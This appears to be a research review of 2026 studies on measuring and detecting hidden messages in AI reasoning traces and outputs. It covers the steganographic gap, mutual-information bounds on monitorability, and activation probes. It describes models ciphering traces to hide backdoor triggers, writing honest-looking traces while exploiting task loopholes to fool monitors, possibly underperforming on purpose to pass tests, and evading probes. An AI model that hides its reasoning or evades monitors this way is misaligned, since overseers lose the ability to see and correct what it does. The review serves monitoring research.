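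The gap doesn't depend only on the number of unfamiliar words. The version with one substitute per side missed only 29 percent of the benefit when it read traces from the version with two, although it too had never learned two of the words. Its familiarity with substitutes in general may have helped.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues also trained a rewriter to narrow the gap without changing the writer's answers. Rewriting usually protects against hidden messages by destroying them, but this rewriter made them readable. The reader's gain rose from about 4 points to 48 while the writer's stayed at 51, so the share of the benefit that the reader missed fell from 93 to 6 percent.

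The third trial is the most realistic. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its traces in a cipher and asked it for programs with a backdoor triggered by one secret input. They then tested whether a model could recover that input from the trace.

| Fine-tuning examples | Writer's success | GPT-4.1's success | GPT-5's success | Share of benefit GPT-5 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 52% | 33% | 32% |
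| 3,000 | 81% | 74% | 42% | 48% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 87% | 46% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 87% | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| 6,000 | 24% | 25% | 0% | 100% |

The last column rises steadily, and the researchers read this as the model getting better at hiding its reasoning. The final row doesn't fit that reading well. After 6,000 examples, the writer could recover the secret only 24 percent of the time. GPT-5 missed everything the writer could recover, but that was much less than before, and the gap in percentage points had more than halved. Anyone who uses the normalised gap should therefore report the writer's benefit next to it.

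Another odd result is that GPT-5 did much worse than GPT-4.1, an older model. The researchers suggest that GPT-4.1 could partly decode the cipher because it came from the same family as the model that wrote the trace, or that GPT-5 has stricter safeguards. If the safeguards were the reason, part of the gap arose because GPT-5 refused to extract a backdoor, not because it couldn't read the trace.

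### When the gap gives a false reading

A reader can miss information because it is less able than the writer. Suppose a trace contains a noisy clue to a yes-or-no question. The writer knows how to weigh the clue and gets 69 percent of answers right. The reader can't make sense of it, always answers "yes", and gets 50 percent right. The writer scores 19 points higher even though it hid nothing.

A weak reader can also produce the opposite error. In the first trial, an unscrambled trace raised the smaller model's accuracy from 15 to 93 percent. It gained 78 points, compared with the writer's 59, because it started out much less accurate. This extra gain was large enough to hide real interference, so the gap was still negative with a fifth of the words scrambled.

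Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues recommend comparing several readers of different abilities. A gap that persists with very capable readers is better evidence of hiding than one that appears only with weak readers. Letting the readers think for longer also helps. On the coin-flip traces, this made the gap smaller, and the readers more often worked out what the substitute words meant.

Even a capable reader may have trouble with an unfamiliar style. In another experiment, the researchers taught a 30-billion-parameter model six ways to conceal an applicant's nationality in a summary of a loan application. Nationality determined the correct decision. Some methods used formatting or word choice, and others used meaning, such as presenting the same job history as a strength or a weakness. The model could decode its own summaries perfectly, while a reader trained on ordinary summaries had an expected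 accuracy of about 70 percent.

The gap ranged from 27 to 52 points across the six methods. But the largest figure, for a method that varied the capitalisation of headings, was inflated because the unfamiliar style led the reader to accept applications regardless of the finances. When the researchers asked the reader to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48 to 65 percent, which would reduce the gap from 52 points to about 35.

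The researchers used the same summaries to criticise a test from Anthropic, which was the only frontier developer to have publicly reported checking for encoded reasoning. In this test, another model paraphrases a reasoning model's traces. One copy of the base model is then trained on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If both copies do equally well, the exact wording probably carried nothing important.

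That conclusion depends on whether the paraphrasing removed any code. With instructions adapted from Anthropic's, the rewriter left five of the six signals readable at least 84 percent of the time. More aggressive instructions disrupted all four signals based on formatting or word choice, but they also damaged the content of 16 percent of summaries. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses. So if the copy trained on paraphrases did worse, the cause could be a lost code or an altered fact. The researchers planted these simple signals, and signals that arise during ordinary training may be more fragile.

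A gap of zero can also be misleading. In a related loan experiment, a model learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a negative tone and those of another in a positive one. The reader's decisions were right 88 percent of the time, the same as the writer's, because anyone can pick up on tone. By this definition nothing was hidden, but the summaries were still unfair.

The deeper problem is that the tester has to choose the question. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues proved that no finite list of test questions catches every hidden message, because some message will affect none of the listed questions and still matter for another one. Adding questions to the list never makes a message easier to miss.

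A test can also miss hidden content if it leaves out something the model will see in real use. Suppose a model's trace hides one bit, and the model leaks a file only if that bit matches a second bit that it will see in real use, such as whether the date is odd or even. If the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the test leaves it out, the hidden bit doesn't help predict the leak, so the gap is zero. If the test includes the date, the hidden bit determines whether the model leaks the file.

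A model that recognised the test could also do badly on purpose. It couldn't just ignore its trace, because that would look suspicious. It would have to do about as badly as the reader to close the gap between them. Testers can make this harder by using several readers and keeping their identities secret.

### When a trace can help a monitor

The steganographic gap compares two readers of a trace. A developer might first want to know whether the trace affects what the model does. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) identifies the conditions necessary for a monitor to benefit from reading the trace.

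Call the prompt $X$, the trace $Z$ and the output $O$. The condition is

$$I(Z;O \mid X) > 0$$

The left side is the mutual information between trace and output given the prompt, or how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. If it is zero, the trace does not help a monitor that already has the prompt predict any property of the output.

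A positive value isn't enough, because the shared information may concern the wrong thing. Let $Y$ be the property that the monitor cares about, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Since $Y$ depends only on the prompt and the output, the shared information splits into two parts:

$$I(Z;O \mid X) = I(Z;Y \mid X) + I(Z;O \mid X,Y)$$

Suppose a model cheats half the time and, independently, names its main variable "total" or "result" with equal probability. If the trace reveals only the variable's name, it shares 1 bit of information with the output, but that bit is entirely in the second term, so the monitor learns nothing about cheating.

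The first term can't guarantee a benefit either. Suppose the model cheats 10 percent of the time, and the trace shifts the estimate to 5 percent in some cases and 20 percent in others. The trace gives information about cheating, but "not cheating" remains the best guess every time, so the monitor's accuracy doesn't change. The first term does limit how large the benefit can be. With information in nats, the trace can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2I(Z;Y \mid X)}$, so 0.02 nats can add no more than 20 percentage points.

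Real monitors fall short of the ideal for two reasons. A monitor may wrongly predict which output will follow from the trace, which Anwar, Bakker and colleagues call the information gap. It may also predict the output correctly but misjudge whether it counts as cheating, which they call elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to be the main problem with current models, and the information gap to become the main problem if models learn to encode their reasoning. Using the model's own predictions of its output would remove the information gap, but would require relying on the model under suspicion.

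### Mutual information during training

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues tested these ideas on three tasks with loopholes. In the programming task, a program earned full reward for passing two visible tests, even if it failed a hidden third one. In the mathematics task, any negative number counted as correct. In the last task, a model translated theorems into a formal language, and any translation that compiled earned the reward, even if it had no content. The models had seven billion parameters, and another model of the same size read each prompt and trace and judged whether the solution was genuine. For the first two tasks, the researchers used hints or examples to make sure the models would try the loopholes.

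In the mathematics and theorem tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when training rewarded only success at the task. The models wrote traces that looked like honest attempts, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave answers that exploited the loophole, although nothing in the training had penalised them for admitting this. Also rewarding the models for passing the monitor made the problem worse in all three tasks.

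With that extra reward, mutual information and the monitor's accuracy fell together in the programming and mathematics tasks, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87, but in the theorem task the correlation was −0.1. A fall in mutual information may therefore be a useful warning sign in some settings, but it can't replace testing the monitor.

The researchers then added a reward for mutual information, the same kind that had restored some readability after training for shorter traces. The programming model stopped cheating during training, the mathematics model never started, and cheating in the theorem task became less common but did not disappear.

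Another model rated the final traces from 0 to 4 for readability and for completeness:

| Task | Rewards used in training | Readability | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Task | 4.00 | 0.81 |
| Programming | Task and passing the monitor | 4.00 | 1.67 |
| Programming | Both, plus mutual information | 3.99 | 2.60 |
| Mathematics | Task | 3.97 | 2.13 |
| Mathematics | Task and passing the monitor | 3.95 | 3.27 |
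| Mathematics | Both, plus mutual information | 3.95 | 3.33 |
| Theorems | Task | 4.00 | 0.98 |
| Theorems | Task and passing the monitor | 4.00 | 0.97 |
| Theorems | Both, plus mutual information | 4.00 | 2.47 |

Readability was almost perfect throughout, so it couldn't be used to detect that the traces were misleading the monitor. Completeness could also be misleading. In the mathematics task, it rose from 2.13 to 3.27 when training also rewarded passing the monitor, even though the monitor had become less accurate. The model had apparently learned to write out more complete reasoning without following it.

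A trace can also share more information with the model's output without the model reasoning more openly. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B with the mutual-information reward on graduate-level science questions. When the prompt explained that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of traces that stated the answer at least twice rose from 4 to 55 percent, and the information estimate rose by about a quarter. A judge model found deliberate gaming in only about 1 percent of traces, and the researchers regard the overall effect as small.

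A more serious weakness is that a private code can also earn this reward, because the reward uses the writer's own probabilities. In another experiment, a three-billion-parameter model solved simple equations and was rewarded during training for making the monitor expect a wrong answer. Without the mutual-information reward, the model left out steps, and its accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to about 60 percent.

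The researchers ran the experiment five times with the mutual-information reward. In one run the model gave up on fooling the monitor and wrote clear traces. In three, it partly succeeded, sometimes by including mistakes that it ignored when it answered. In the fifth, it wrote text that the monitor couldn't follow. That run had by far the highest mutual information, but the model could no longer solve the equations. (The monitor in this run also had instructions to tolerate missing steps, which had closed off the easier way to fool it.)

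Anwar, Bakker and colleagues suggest calculating the reward with another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's, so that a private code would earn little. They left this for future work because it would make the information harder to estimate. The reward would then be close to the reader's side of the steganographic gap and would raise the same problem of finding a suitable reader.

### Looking for the secret inside the model

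Both approaches described so far judge a trace by what a model does after reading it. *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the activations of the model that sends the hidden message. Its experiments involve messages hidden in a model's outputs, not reasoning in traces, so they are only indirect evidence about hidden reasoning.

The researchers imagined a company that runs an open model on its own computers to protect sensitive data, unaware that someone has trained the model to leak that data. They fine-tuned five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters to take a four-character secret from the prompt and hide it in a natural-looking reply of 32 tokens. They then trained probes, which are small models, to recover the secret from the larger models' activations.

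A clean model's activations also contain some information about the secret, because the secret is in the prompt. The researchers therefore compared each model with its version before fine-tuning, and flagged it only if the probe did better on the fine-tuned model at every layer they examined. A linear probe and a small neural network probe each flagged four of the five models, and together they flagged all five.

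Further training can defeat this kind of detection. When the researchers trained all five models against a linear probe that they kept updating, the models evaded both kinds of probe and still delivered the whole secret 58 to 79 percent of the time.

The remedy was to change the test prompts. To hide a secret from a probe, a model has to mix it with something that varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose the secret is one bit, and prompts begin with "Can you" (counted as 0) or "Could you" (counted as 1) equally often. The model's internal signal is 0 if the secret matches the opening and 1 if it doesn't. The signal is then 0 half the time whatever the secret is, so a probe can't recover the secret from the signal alone. If every prompt begins with "Can you", the signal equals the secret, and the probe can recover it.

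Westphal and colleagues proved a general version of this:

$$I(S;R \mid C) \ge H(S \mid C) - \eta - \delta$$

Here $S$ is the secret, $C$ is the content of the reply, and $R$ is the part of the activations related to that content. The incidental wording has at most $\eta$ bits of freedom remaining, and the recipient misses at most $\delta$ bits of information about the secret. A secret of four printable characters has about 26.3 bits. If the wording has 10 bits of freedom and the recipient misses at most 1 bit, at least 15.3 bits must show up in $R$.

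To reduce that freedom, the researchers wrote prompts from fixed templates such as "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?" and varied only the topic. As they replaced more of the ordinary test prompts with these, the probes recovered more of the secret. Both kinds of probe could again tell all five models from their original versions. The models still delivered the whole secret 52 to 77 percent of the time, because the templates restricted only the prompts and left the replies free enough to carry it.

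Part of the improvement could come from uniform prompts, which make any pattern easier to find. When the researchers kept the whole prompt fixed and changed only the secret, the probes recovered a lot even from clean models. Comparing each model with its original version guards against that error, but it requires a clean original, which brings back a milder form of the missing-reference problem. A company that suspects a modified copy of a public model can download the original, but a developer that suspects its own training has only earlier versions of the model and has to assume they were clean.

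The testers also knew the secrets and used them to train the probes. They didn't test a sender that had also trained against the template prompts. The theory predicts that such a sender would fail, but it assumes that activations divide neatly into content and incidental wording, which real activations may not do.

Adapting the method to hidden reasoning would be harder. The hidden content would be a series of intermediate results that change as the model writes, so before training a probe to detect them, a tester would need to guess which problem the model was secretly working on.
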